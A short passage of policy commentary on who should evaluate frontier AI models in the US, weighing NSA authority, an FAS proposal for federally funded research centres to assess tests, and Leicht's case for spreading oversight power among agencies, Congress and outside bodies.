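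The NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, and the agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is practical, but the centres it names work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could catch a technical error but would be poorly placed to challenge a decision made for the wrong reasons.

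Leicht would spread the power more widely, among intelligence and civilian agencies, Congress and outside bodies. He thinks governments are bound to take control of technology this powerful and could use advanced AI to keep that control by monitoring chips and rival developers. If he is right, checks will be easier to build in now than to add later. The NSA's draft rules on cryptography research would be an early test because, according to Ta Nea, foreign cryptographers at American companies could lose access to their own work if it were classified.
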